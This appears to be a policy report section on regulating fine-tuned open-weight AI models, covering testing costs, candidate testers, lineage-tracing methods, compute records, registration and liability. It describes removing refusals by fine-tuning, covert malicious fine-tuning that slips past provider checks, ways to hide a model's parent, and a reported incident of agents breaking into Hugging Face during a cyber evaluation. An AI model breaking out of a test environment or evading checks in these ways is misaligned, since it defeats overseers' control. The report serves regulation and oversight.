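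Finding the last ten models would cost an extra $483 million, or about $48 million each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm the models might do. If each missed model had a 1% chance of causing a billion dollars of damage, the expected damage would be $10 million per model, and the government should accept missing them. If the chance were 10%, the expected damage would be $100 million per model, and the government should pay to find them.

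The total cost depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the screening test wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, the total would rise from $17 million to about $57 million. A more sensitive test that found 45 of the dangerous models would add only $250,000 in full assessments. A regulator could also switch to a screening test that cost twice as much, $1,000, without raising the total if the better test halved the number of false alarms.

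A false-alarm rate of 2% is plausible only if most derivatives are far from the threshold, because ten runs on a cyber range can't reliably classify a model near it. The number of models to screen could also be much larger. Developers add about 200 Qwen derivatives a day to Hugging Face, or 73,000 a year, and screening all of them at $500 each would cost $36.5 million a year.

Finding people to run the tests may be harder than finding the money. If each of the 239 full assessments took one team one to two weeks, as METR's do, they would keep five to nine teams busy all year.

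Researchers have found ways to shorten the tests. The method in *EarlyEval* predicts from the early steps of a run whether the agent will succeed, so the tester can stop the run. On three benchmarks, it used substantially fewer steps and tokens and kept the agents' success rates almost unchanged. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44–70% of the tasks. The shorter tests still ranked about nine in ten pairs of agents correctly, even when the agents used scaffolds that were not used to choose the tasks.

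They were worse at predicting an agent's score on the full benchmark. With an unfamiliar scaffold, the predictions explained 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% in the easiest setting. This is a problem for a law that sets its threshold at a particular score. A regulator could avoid it by choosing a reference model, preferably an open one that anyone can run, and covering any derivative that outperforms it in the same scaffold, because the test would then only have to rank two models.

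### Five possible testers

Nobody is well placed on every count. The table compares the candidates.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Capacity | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | Complete, including training records | Usually low | None | Its own models | None needed to test its own model |
| Upstream developer | Complete for the base model; published derivatives only | High at the largest companies | Low | Its own model family | Whatever its licence gives it |
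| Government institutes | Any published model | High | High | A few prominent models at a time | Substantial only at the European Commission |
| Private auditors | Whatever the client provides | Varies | The client pays them | Could grow with demand | None unless a law requires audits |
| Model hubs | Every file on their site | Could run tests that others design | Depends on their owners | Large, if testing is automatic | Can remove models from their own site |

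The fine-tuner is the obvious first candidate to test a modified model, since it knows what it trained the model to do. But Williams and colleagues point out that fine-tuners may know too little about the base model to identify the risks of their changes. Fine-tuners also have a reason to want a low score.

A fine-tuner would need a ready-made test, because the person-week of work to build the environment itself would cost 12 times as much as the $500 screening test. But a ready-made test given to 10,000 people would soon leak. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents looked up a benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the tasks. The regulator could keep the test on its own servers and have fine-tuners upload their models to be scored. People who publish their models would lose nothing, but the accounting company, which keeps its bug-fixer private, might well object.

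Cyber tests can also be dangerous to run. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI cyber evaluation, according to METR's August 2026 investigation. It would be unwise to ask thousands of hobbyists to run such tests when a company with OpenAI's resources can lose control of one.

### What upstream developers can find out before release

An upstream developer can fine-tune its own model for dangerous tasks before releasing the weights. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model family. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They made the larger gpt-oss model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

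The fine-tuned model remained less capable overall than OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below the "High" thresholds in its safety framework. In biology, fine-tuning improved many scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. In cybersecurity, it made little difference. The score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

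DeepSWE and similar runs don't show how much fine-tuning adds to a strong open model that its developer has already trained heavily as an agent. In the cyber tests the gain was small, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to that earlier training. The model never refused them, so removing refusals could not improve its results. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and practice at hacking did little to fix them.

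The study probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve. Its training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and its scaffolds were simple. More attempts would also help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries is feasible for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed on a live network.

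OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the answer, since the results contributed to its decision to release the model. It asked outsiders to review the method, as METR (2025) describes. METR made 17 recommendations and classified six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table shows eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology but didn't disclose them.

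The review's recommendations had to be achievable in 14 business days, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, though it removed one reference to a confidential draft.

METR notes that the study did not consider a better-resourced company, such as a biology start-up, that retrained the model heavily and then released the new weights for others to build on. Cursor's training of Kimi K2.5 was on that scale, although Cursor sells access to the result and did not set out to build a weapon. An upstream study of this kind therefore gives some evidence of what an attacker with a few million dollars could do alone, but much less of what a chain of modifiers could do.

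A law could require such studies from any developer that publishes a sufficiently capable model. It would have to let an outside body choose their scope, and it should require the developer to state in advance what result would stop the release.

### What government institutes have tested

Government institutes can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation because they can download it. AISI used this access in its July 2026 comparison to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on the 70 separate cyber tasks, which vary from novice to expert difficulty, and on cyber ranges including "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Attacking that network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

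On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the range, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI concluded that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skill, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the separate tasks but did worse on the range.

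The estimate has several weaknesses. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. It regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The strongest closed models improved sharply in April 2026, so the gap may have widened again. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will match that improvement.

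AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its counterpart in the US Department of Commerce, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The table combines the institutes' figures with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

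| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models. The institutes infer that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and was built with a path for the attacker, so real networks would often be harder to attack.

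One success in ten runs is a weak basis for a legal finding. The exact 95% interval is 0.3% to 45%, so the result shows that Kimi K3's success rate is below a 50% threshold but not whether it is above a 10% one. A hundred runs would narrow the interval and, at GLM-5.2's price, would cost about $4,600, a trivial sum for a government. Hosting was a bigger obstacle, because the way UK AISI and CAISI had to host Kimi K3 limited them to a selection of their tests. They based their overall estimate of its cyber skill on ExploitBench alone.

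The institutes tested the model quickly. They reported within a week of its release and before the planned date for releasing the weights, after which a test can no longer affect whether anyone outside the company gets them. CAISI was similarly quick with Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, evaluating its cyber, software, science and mathematics skills in November 2025, the month it came out.

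But all of these are prominent base models. Testing four of them in about nine months is far short of completing 239 full assessments a year, and neither institute can order a Chinese company to withhold its weights. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards and doesn't license products.

The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate models itself and have them recalled, but only if their developer counts as a provider, and most fine-tuners do not. It can more easily use its powers on the upstream developer of a systemic-risk model, for example by asking what the developer did to find out how others might modify the model.

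### Auditors and hubs

Private auditors could add capacity that governments lack. Two California bills from 2025 proposed ways to organise them. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm from their models. AB 1405 would create a state enrolment system for AI auditors and set rules for their conduct and independence.

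The reward in SB 813 would attract companies that have customers and assets to protect. A start-up that sells a coding agent to banks might pay for a certificate that reduces its legal risk. Someone who publishes a hacking agent under a pseudonym doesn't expect to be sued, so the reward gives them no reason to get certified. The price is also a barrier for honest hobbyists, unless auditors offer a cheap screening test as well as a full assessment.

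Auditors also depend on the people they audit. METR's review of OpenAI's study was careful and critical, but OpenAI set its scope and had to approve the published account. A small auditor with one large client would find it harder to object. Registration helps if the state can deregister auditors who pass everyone. It would help more if a public body assigned the auditor and paid for the audit with a levy on large developers. Some of the state laws already similarly charge these developers for the regulator's costs.

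Model hubs have the best access to published derivatives. Hugging Face could automatically run a screening test on each uploaded model and post the result on the model's page. The test would have to cost much less than $500, since testing 200 Qwen derivatives a day at that price would cost $100,000 a day. A hub could run fewer tests by skipping models that are only compressed versions of others, and by waiting to test the rest until people start to download them.

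A hub's business depends on developers uploading models, so it has a reason not to flag too many. Fine-tuners could also move to another site, such as Alibaba's, and a hub that removes a model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A hub is therefore better suited to running a regulator's test than to deciding what counts as passing.

### When a test of the base model can cover its derivatives

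Most of a derivative's ability usually comes from its base model, so one good test of the base model could spare thousands of fine-tuners a test of their own. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose that under the EU's AI Act the upstream developer would test and document the base model with standard benchmarks, and whoever modifies it would test the adapted version in its intended context. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight base model, and investigators can later use that copy to check whether a harmful output came from the original or from the modification.

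Standard benchmarks of the released model aren't enough, because the test has to reflect what a fine-tuner could easily do to it. Testers should at least remove the model's refusals first. Researchers have used fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples to reverse training meant to make models resist harmful modification (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). Testers should also give the model good tools and several attempts.

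The regulator then needs to estimate how much further fine-tuning might raise the score. Suppose the line on a cyber test is 60 and the best evidence suggests that a small fine-tuning run adds at most 15 points. A base model that scores 40 would then reach 55 at most, so its fine-tuners could skip the test. Fine-tuners of a base model that scores 52 would have to screen their models. If the base model already scores 65, screening its derivatives would waste money, because nearly all of them are above the line. The regulator would instead ask what each fine-tuner did to the safeguards.

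In the earlier example, suppose the 10,000 derivatives come from 20 base models, and 8,000 come from base models well below the line. Assessing the 20 base models would cost $1 million, and screening the other 2,000 derivatives would cost another $1 million. If all 50 dangerous derivatives were among those 2,000, the screening test would flag 79 models, and assessing those fully would cost about $4 million. The total would be about $6 million instead of $17 million, and the testers would still miss ten of the dangerous derivatives.

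The weak point is the 15-point margin. OpenAI's study suggests a small margin for cyber skill, but it covered only gpt-oss, whose general weaknesses as an agent held it back. Kimi K3 might differ. The Decoder notes that its cyber scores are weak compared with its general scores, and suggests this could be because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, an unproven allegation by a US official. Anthropic's models block advanced hacking requests, so if the allegation is true, Kimi K3's training data would have included few examples of such work. A capable general agent that lacks only practice at hacking could gain a lot from a little training in it. The margin should therefore be larger for a base model whose cyber score is low for its general ability.

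A full worst-case study like OpenAI's would measure the margin directly, but it would be expensive. If it cost $2 million, it would be cheaper than screening each derivative at $500 only for a base model with more than 4,000 derivatives. Requiring such a study is reasonable for the most popular model families but excessive for the rest. The margin also covers only small training runs. A developer who trains on Cursor's scale has changed the model enough to need a separate test, and can afford it.

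The base model's test results should expire, like other test results, because fine-tuners get better practice tasks and stronger models to learn from. The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured means a base model released today may soon be an unattractive starting point for attackers, which makes old results less important. It also means the list of base models needs review several times a year. In June, GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open model AISI had tested, and Kimi K3 beat it in July.

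Until the result expires, a regulator could check whether the margin still holds by screening a random sample of derivatives from the exempt families. Screening 300 derivatives would cost $150,000. If the margin had failed so badly that 1% of the exempt derivatives were above the line, a test that finds 80% of such models would flag at least one of them about nine times in ten. Harmless models would also trigger a few false alarms, so the regulator would need a full assessment before ending a family's exemption.

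## How could small fine-tuners be identified?

A regulator can download a published model and test what it can do, but the regulator still has to find out who made the model and which base model they used. If the maker never published the model, the regulator has nothing to test.

Suppose three people want an agent that finds weaknesses in company networks. They download a strong open-weight model, rent a server with eight H100 chips for five days and train the model on hacking exercises. The run takes 960 GPU-hours, about a twentieth of the EU's lower fixed threshold, and costs $2,880 at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour. They upload the result to Hugging Face under a made-up name. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether they are enthusiasts who value their privacy or criminals who want to stay hidden.

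### Publishing on a model hub

Uploading the model makes public the file, the account name, the date and whatever the team writes on the model's page. Hugging Face has a field for naming the base model, which supplies the data for family trees of derivative models. But the field is optional, and there is no mechanism for checking the answers, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*.

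*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, found that 568,496 of the 1,922,385 models on the site (29.6%) had a recorded base model. The records are more complete than that figure suggests, because some of the other models were trained from scratch and have no base model.

Estimates of how many models lack a model card conflict. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% have none, whereas Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67%. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an earlier analysis of more than 800,000 models, may explain the difference. It found that at least 36% had no card, and about 60% had either no card or one that was uninformative about the model's origins. From a manual reading of 500 cards, it also estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent. Many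 named only the original model at the top of the family tree.

Model cards are most often missing where a regulator most needs them. Laufer and colleagues found that models with a recorded parent or child nearly always have a card, while models with no recorded relatives often have none. A fine-tuner who doesn't declare a base model has therefore often published no model card either.

Software can predict some of the missing information about models. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for the licence and for the method of modification were empty. The method matters because a regulator would want to skip models that have merely been compressed. Classifiers predicted the missing entries from each model's tags and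 configuration file settings, which raised the number of traceable chains of modification from 31,795 to 131,788. A regulator could use such predictions to decide where to look, but not to prove that anybody had fine-tuned a particular model.

European food law handles long supply chains with a simpler rule, known as "one step back, one step forward". Every food business must be able to name the businesses that supplied it and the businesses it supplied. Nobody has to know the whole chain, because investigators can follow it from one business to the next.

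A fine-tuner could easily record where its model came from by noting the name and checksum of the file it downloaded (a checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents). Recording who receives the modified model is harder, since anyone can download most open models without giving a name. Food law has a similar gap, because shops don't have to record their customers, but shoppers rarely process the food and resell it, while someone who downloads a model may well modify it further.

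The backward record also works only if nearly every fine-tuner keeps it. If each has a 70% chance of doing so, investigators can trace a chain of four modifications back to its start only 24% of the time.

Recording which models a new model was built from would do little harm to privacy. Requiring real names on model pages would do much more, because some people have good reasons to use a pseudonym, such as an employer or government that disapproves of their work. A hub could check identities privately and display only the pseudonym, but it would then hold a list of names that hackers would want to steal.

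The three-person team leaves the base-model field blank and writes one line of description. The public sees a pseudonym and a date. Hugging Face also has the account's email address, which the team may have created just to register.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Researchers have developed tests that can identify a model's parent when the model's maker hasn't named it. The tests differ mainly in how much access the tester needs.

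The test that Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) describe in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* requires only the ability to send prompts to the model. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model, possible parent models and unrelated "control" models, and count how often each one produces the same next token as the suspect. If one candidate matches the suspect significantly more often than every other model does, they conclude that it is the parent.

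*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares samples of a model's weights with a library of 37 base models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use the complete weights. A typical language model consists of a stack of blocks, and each block has matrices that read from the model's running state and matrices that write back to it. Thakur and Khoury multiply the matching ones to get a square matrix M with d rows. Training builds up the diagonal of M in all models, related or not, so they subtract that shared part:

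R = M − (tr(M) ÷ d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices. It is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose a block of one model gives an M with rows (3, 1) and (0, 3), and the same block of an unrelated model gives (3, 0) and (1, 3). Their cosine similarity is 18 ÷ 19, or 0.95. Subtracting the average of each matrix's diagonal, which is 3 for both, from its diagonal entries leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0) for one model and (0, 0) and (1, 0) for the other, and their similarity falls to 0. If light fine-tuning changed the first block to (3.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 3.1), its similarity to the original after the same step would still be 0.99. This example exaggerates the problem, since the similarity between independent GPT-2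 models was only 0.027 before the subtraction and 0.0015 after it.

Ogawa and colleagues try to reconstruct a whole family tree of models, including which models descend from which. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it keep part of that increase. The method measures these increases between every pair of models and finds the tree that fits them best.

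| Test | What the tester needs | Published result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Replies to up to 3,000 prompts | 90–95% of the parents named were right, and the test found 80–90% of derived models | Covers models of up to 4 billion parameters; heavy further training may hide the link |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | No errors on 13 derived and 107 unrelated pairs | Finds no match if someone has added layers |
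| Thakur and Khoury | Both sets of weights, same architecture | Perfect separation of 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs of small models | Cannot show which model came first |
| Ogawa and colleagues | The probabilities a model gives to set texts | Right parent 74% of the time in families of 7 to 9 models | Needs the training examples to do this well, and every model in the family |

When one of the models is a well-known base model, its release date usually shows which came first. The order is harder to determine within a chain of little-known derivatives.

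A tester who names the wrong parent may accuse an innocent person. If a regulator used a test like that of Nikolić and colleagues and it named parents for 200 models a day, 10 to 20 of the names would be wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed link, so their tool gives no firm verdict when the estimated probability of descent is between 50% and 90%. They describe a 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived a model from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis after the group's files were taken down.

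Small training runs are the easiest to trace to their parent models because they change the weights so little. One fine-tune that Bin Adil and Aamir examined had a similarity of 0.9998 to its Llama parent, so close that their tool mistook it for a compressed copy. This is useful for regulators, since compute triggers miss these small runs. Heavier training makes a model harder to trace. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also warns that older fingerprinting methods largely reflect the subject matter of a model's training, so they can confuse two unrelated models trained on similar text.

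Upstream developers can make tracing easier by planting a mark before release, for example by training the model to give a set reply to a secret prompt. The evidence on whether these marks survive fine-tuning is mixed. In *KinGuard* (2026), two passes of fine-tuning erased one kind entirely. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), another kind survived three passes in nearly all the marked models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Both papers promote their own marking methods, and these tests used ordinary fine-tuning.

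Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can also reorder or rescale the weights, which can change the file without changing the model's behaviour. This defeats some simpler comparisons but doesn't affect Thakur and Khoury's score. Training a new model on the parent's outputs leaves no link between the two models' weights, but it takes far more work than fine-tuning.

The three-person team did none of this, so a test of the weights would probably identify the base model within minutes. Checking the roughly 200 Qwen derivatives that appear each day would take one computer less than seven hours. These checks would barely affect privacy because the files are already public. But the regulator would learn which model the team started from without learning who the team is.

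### Renting the chips

Cloud providers know who their customers are, or at least who pays. In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use these providers as intermediaries to keep records, verify customers' activities and help enforce the rules. According to Ansari, Heim and colleagues consider this highly feasible because providers already record chip type, hours and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. Egan and Heim suggest that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

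President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold for computing clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, whereas the three-person team rented eight. Ansari treats the order as a precedent for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but the Department of Commerce had only proposed a rule requiring such checks when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act does not require cloud providers to identify their customers.

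Lowering the reporting level far enough to include the team would not work, because the provider would also have to report ordinary businesses. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot on one eight-chip server uses 5,760 GPU-hours a month, six times as many as the team. Puri found the same overlap between harmful campaigns and ordinary business uses. The three people could also open separate accounts, and each would then use only 320 GPU-hours, or one chip for about 13 days.

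Providers could try to separate training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 5,000 are training models, and the classifier is right about 95% of each group. It would flag 4,750 customers who are training and 4,750 who aren't. The flagged customers would include people training spam filters and image classifiers, and the flag would not distinguish them from someone building a hacking agent. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise than other training, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which looks like ordinary use of a model.

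The EU's rules on explosives precursors show how a check on buyers can work even for small purchases. Members of the public can't buy hydrogen peroxide stronger than 12% without a licence, and many countries don't offer one. A seller that supplies a business must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep the information for 18 months. It must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours, whatever the quantity.

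The rule works because concentrated peroxide has few household uses, so sellers can infer something about a buyer from the concentration. A GPU-hour is the same whether the customer is training a spam filter or a hacking agent. A strong open-weight model resembles the restricted chemical more closely, and its developer could check the identity of everyone who downloads it. But unlike peroxide, the model can be copied, so a single approved person could upload it elsewhere.

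Record-keeping transfers best to small runs, which are too common to report. A compute provider can check every customer's identity and keep billing records without reporting anyone. This would reduce privacy, since students and journalists who rent a single chip would also have to identify themselves. It would also miss people who use their own hardware, a foreign provider or somebody else's identity.

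In the team's case, the provider has a payment card and a record of 960 GPU-hours. It has no reason to look at either.

### Using a hosted fine-tuning service

Some companies fine-tune models for customers. The customer uploads examples or exercises, picks a base model and pays, and the company trains the model on its own machines. The company knows more than any other intermediary before a model is published, because it can see the base model, the training data and the customer's account, and can test the result before handing it over.

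If the three-person team uploaded its hacking exercises to such a service, the company running it could ask what the exercises were for, as chemical sellers must. A security firm would have a good reason for using them, and the company could check whether the customer is one.

However, customers can disguise their data. Williams and colleagues cite research on covert malicious fine-tuning, which is designed to get harmful training past a provider's checks. Software repair exercises would look harmless even if the customer meant to use the model for attacks. With reinforcement learning, a customer may be able to keep the test environment on its own computer, so the service sees the model's attempts but not the system the model is being trained on.

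Strict checks would also send some customers elsewhere. Free training software is widely available, and running it on rented chips, as the team did here, takes only moderate skill.

Inspecting training data is more intrusive than checking a customer's identity. The accounting company's bug reports contain its source code and perhaps details of its clients' finances. The company would probably accept an automatic scan for hacking material, since email services scan for viruses in a similar way, but it probably wouldn't accept someone at the service reading its files.

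### Registering

Williams and colleagues propose registration for some modifiers. A short form can connect a particular model to a particular person, which lineage tests and billing records can't do.

The rule misses people who refuse to comply and people who have never heard of it, and hobbyists may well be in the second group. Food law has less trouble with this because most food businesses have premises that inspectors can visit. Williams and colleagues note that fine-tuners are spread across the globe.

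Hubs could make the duty to register harder to overlook by asking about it during the upload. Uploaders would state whether their model met the conditions for registering, such as starting from a base model on the regulator's list, and would enter a registration number if it did. The regulator could then run lineage tests on the models without a number. If a test showed that one of them descended from a listed base model, the hub could label it or ask its uploader for an explanation.

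A register of people who build hacking agents would be valuable to criminals and to governments that want to recruit or arrest them. The regulator should keep the names confidential, publish only the number of entries, and delete each entry once its model is no longer in use.

If the three people are enthusiasts, they can register privately and keep their pseudonym on the hub. Criminals will not register, so their upload will show up as an unregistered descendant of a listed model.

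### Investigating after an incident

After an attack, investigators may have the attacker's model file, access to a service that runs the model, or only the traces it left on the victim's network. With the file, they can compare weights. With the service, they can send prompts and use a test like that of Nikolić and colleagues. The traces show which commands the attacker ran, but usually not which model generated them, or even whether a model was involved.

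Suppose investigators find the team's model on a server rented by a hacker who broke into company networks. They can match the file to the one on Hugging Face, because a copy has the same checksum. They can then ask Hugging Face for the account's email address and sign-in records, and ask the cloud provider whether anyone rented chips from one of the same internet addresses shortly before the upload. Whether this identifies the three team members depends on how careful they were and whether the companies still have the records. The hacker may also have no connection to the team beyond having downloaded its model.

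Investigators look closely only at people connected with the incident, usually under a court's supervision, so the intrusion is narrow. But companies have to store everyone's records in advance. Under the food rule, too, businesses keep the information themselves and the authorities ask for it when something goes wrong. The drawback is that investigators act only after somebody has been harmed.

### If the team never publishes

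Suppose the same three people do not publish the model. The hub then has no page for it, and testers have no weights to compare. If the team sells access to the agent online, a regulator that knows about the service can send the agent prompts to identify the base model. If the team uses the agent only for its own work, the regulator cannot send it prompts either.

Registration depends entirely on the team's honesty, because the regulator has no list of unpublished models to compare with the register. The cloud provider still has the billing record but no interest in examining it. A hosted fine-tuning service could notice the exercises, but a team with something to hide would avoid using such a service.

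There is a reasonable argument for accepting this. Anyone can use a published agent, so the regulator would get more for its effort by concentrating on models that spread than on a private agent used by three people. But a private agent may be more dangerous than a published one if its makers built it for an attack, and a criminal group has good reason not to share a tool that works.

Finding the private team before it did harm would require identity checks, stored usage records and inspection of training data for everyone who rents chips or pays for fine-tuning. Those measures would also cover the accounting company, which keeps its bug-fixer private too. The team could avoid them by buying a few graphics cards and training a smaller model at home. Investigators would then probably first see the model on a seized computer.

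## Who is held responsible when the fine-tuner is small, anonymous or abroad?

Even when investigators can name the person who fine-tuned a model, that person may not have known it was dangerous, may have no money, or may live beyond the reach of the courts. Lawmakers can put duties on fine-tuners before any harm occurs or make them pay afterwards. They can also hold responsible the upstream developer, the companies that host or use the model, or whoever commits a crime with it.

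These choices work very differently for different people. Suppose three fine-tuners start from the same strong open-weight model:

- A careful start-up in Ireland trains an agent to find and repair flaws in clients' software. It tests each version, keeps records and sells access.
- A careless student in Spain trains the model on hacking puzzles for a few weekends and publishes it for free under her own name. She never tests it, so she doesn't notice that it has stopped refusing harmful requests.
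- A malicious group lives in a country that won't extradite its members. It trains the model to break into networks, uses it against European companies and publishes a copy under a false name.

### What a fine-tuner should have known

If a duty depends on what the fine-tuner actually knew, the student has no duty, because she never tested the model. Under a "knew or should have known" standard, a court would treat her as knowing whatever a reasonable person in her position would have found out.

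The answer depends partly on what was public at the time. Research cited by Williams and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. A court could therefore expect the student to check whether her model still refused harmful requests, which takes little effort, and to read the upstream developer's warnings. Expecting her to run a cyber range would be harsher, because that takes expertise and can be dangerous.

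Under a negligence rule of thumb associated with the American judge Learned Hand, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose an untested hacking agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $1,000. A $500 screening test that catches 80% of dangerous models would prevent $800 of that, so the student should have run it. If she had trained the model to write product descriptions, with a one in a million chance of the same damage, the test would prevent only 80 cents of expected damage, and the rule would not require it.

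Hacker and Holweg expect each party to do what is possible, reasonable and appropriate given its control over the model, and to test in proportion to the size of its modification. But small training runs can add a lot of capability, so size is an uncertain guide to how much testing is needed. A regulator could make the standard more predictable by publishing a short list of changes that always require a test, such as training on hacking exercises.

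A fine-tuner can also learn about harm after releasing a model. In a 2013 case about Google's autocomplete, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the company had to act once it knew that its software was producing defamatory suggestions. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to people who fine-tune generative models. If a researcher told the student that her model was helping people to attack networks, the student would have to respond, for example by withdrawing it. Withdrawing the model would not affect copies that other people had already downloaded.

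### Lighter rules for small firms and free models

Hacker and Holweg would let small firms that customise existing models follow a simpler procedure. The firm would think through how the change might affect everyone concerned, which they call consequence scanning, follow an established code of conduct and fill in documentation templates. But they would not reduce the firm's liability, because they think small firms should still have to manage the risk of harming others. This distinction is sensible because paperwork costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one, while a victim's loss doesn't depend on the size of the firm.

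Their proposal would also bring more fine-tuners within the EU's AI Act. A fine-tuner would become a provider if they crossed the compute threshold or if consequence scanning revealed a significant increase in risk. Removing a model's refusals by changing its weights would normally count, however little computation it took. So would reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, unless tests showed that the risk had stayed the same. The student and the malicious group would then both be providers, and the start-up might be too. The European Commission expects far fewer modifiers to qualify as providers.

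The weakness is that fine-tuners would scan their own work. The start-up would do it properly, but the student probably would not do it at all.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act also relaxes some duties for developers who publish their weights, because they have given up direct control over how people use the model. Responsibility then shifts towards whoever deploys the model. He warns that too broad an exemption could leave powerful models unregulated, while too narrow a one could discourage useful open work.

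The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by excluding free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). A company that builds such software into a commercial product may still be liable. The student's free model would probably be exempt, but a business that sold a service based on it would not be. The exemption protects hobbyists from ruinous claims, but it also covers free releases, which spread most easily.

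### Suing after the harm

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the fine-tuner was careless and that this caused the harm. The Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). A product is generally defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

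The Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In October the Law Commission proposed extending the UK's equivalent rules to software and AI, but it doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

The start-up would be liable for defects in the agent it sells, because the Directive treats software developers as manufacturers (Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025)). Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available would also be liable. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules, so a fine-tuner can't rely on the base model's release date to avoid them.

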